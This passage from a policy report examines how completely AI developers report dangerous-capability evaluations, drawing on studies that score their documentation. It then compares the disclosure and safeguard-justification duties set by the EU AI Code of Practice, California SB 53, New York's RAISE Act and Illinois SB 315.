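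One objection to publishing high scores measured without safeguards is that they show attackers which models are worth attacking. The Forum warns against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but it also says developers should normally publish general risk levels before and after safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, a statement of whether the model exceeds a danger threshold fixed in advance. Both sides could therefore accept a summary that gives the risk level without safeguards, and how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take with safeguards in place.

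### How complete published reports are

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist. They deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available. At least two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies had a chance to object.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, but individual tests met far fewer. In OpenAI's report on o3, one test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly and another met eight of 22. No test met more than 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, or more than five of 19 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which include giving full details of how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities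 and specifying what would have falsified the report's conclusions.

Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio used the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the version it used, but SecureBio published its recommended method only later, and few readers would have known that the choice of version could hide an improvement.

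Broader studies give higher scores. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Some leading developers, including Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in safety topics such as deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's much lower result on STREAM is consistent with its 80% here, because STREAM covers the details of particular tests and the Atlas covers documentation in general.

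Even a perfect score would show only that a developer had described its tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of good testing. The STREAM study also leaves out red teaming and trials with people, because version 1 of the checklist covers only benchmarks. The study therefore provides little evidence about how fully developers report safeguard tests. GovAI's proposals for standard reporting on safeguards would help fill this gap.

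### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that does not sign it must show compliance by other means.

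The Code's safety and security chapter comes closest to requiring a sufficiency argument. A signatory must define the level of risk it will accept, including a safety margin, and may release a model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Its safeguards must be able to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. It must also justify its decision in detail in a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

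Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

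These duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Act separately requires public summaries of training data, but a duty to publish does not ensure that a summary is useful. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave the summaries it assessed an average grade of about C for transparency.

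California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, as *California's SB 53* (2026) in the National Law Review explains. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review the adequacy of their safeguards before release and how they use third parties to assess those safeguards. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement.

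The law leaves out some misuse. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It may therefore not cover an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step. The law also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the law lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the original text for five years. An investigator could then check whether the developer had redacted honestly. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the law does not require anyone outside the company to comment on whether the redactions mislead.

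New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that on March 27, 2026, the governor signed amendments that bring the Act closer to California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, which could make the duties more specific. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that version and replaced it with an article centred on transparency and reporting.

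| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Justifying safeguards | Detailed justification to the AI Office | Description of the review process and summaries of assessments | Similar to California |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Developer describes its use | Similar to California |
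| Public summary | Only where necessary for managing the risk | Framework, plus a report with each new model | Similar to California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Of the three, only the EU Code requires a developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer proposes the standard for what is acceptable. California requires developers to describe their assessment, and New York will do the same. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that California's SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent" when safety calls for demonstrated abilities and verified compliance.

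The state legislators chose this approach deliberately. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 leaves out the annual third-party audits required in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the US think tank CSIS, finds that only the more modest state proposals, which mirror what companies already do, have become law. The US government wants a federal law that could override these state laws.

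Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety framework requirements, which is easier to establish than whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient.

California's law gives a published framework some force, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But this also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. It would be much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "respond appropriately" than a promise to restrict access if a universal jailbreak still works after three days.
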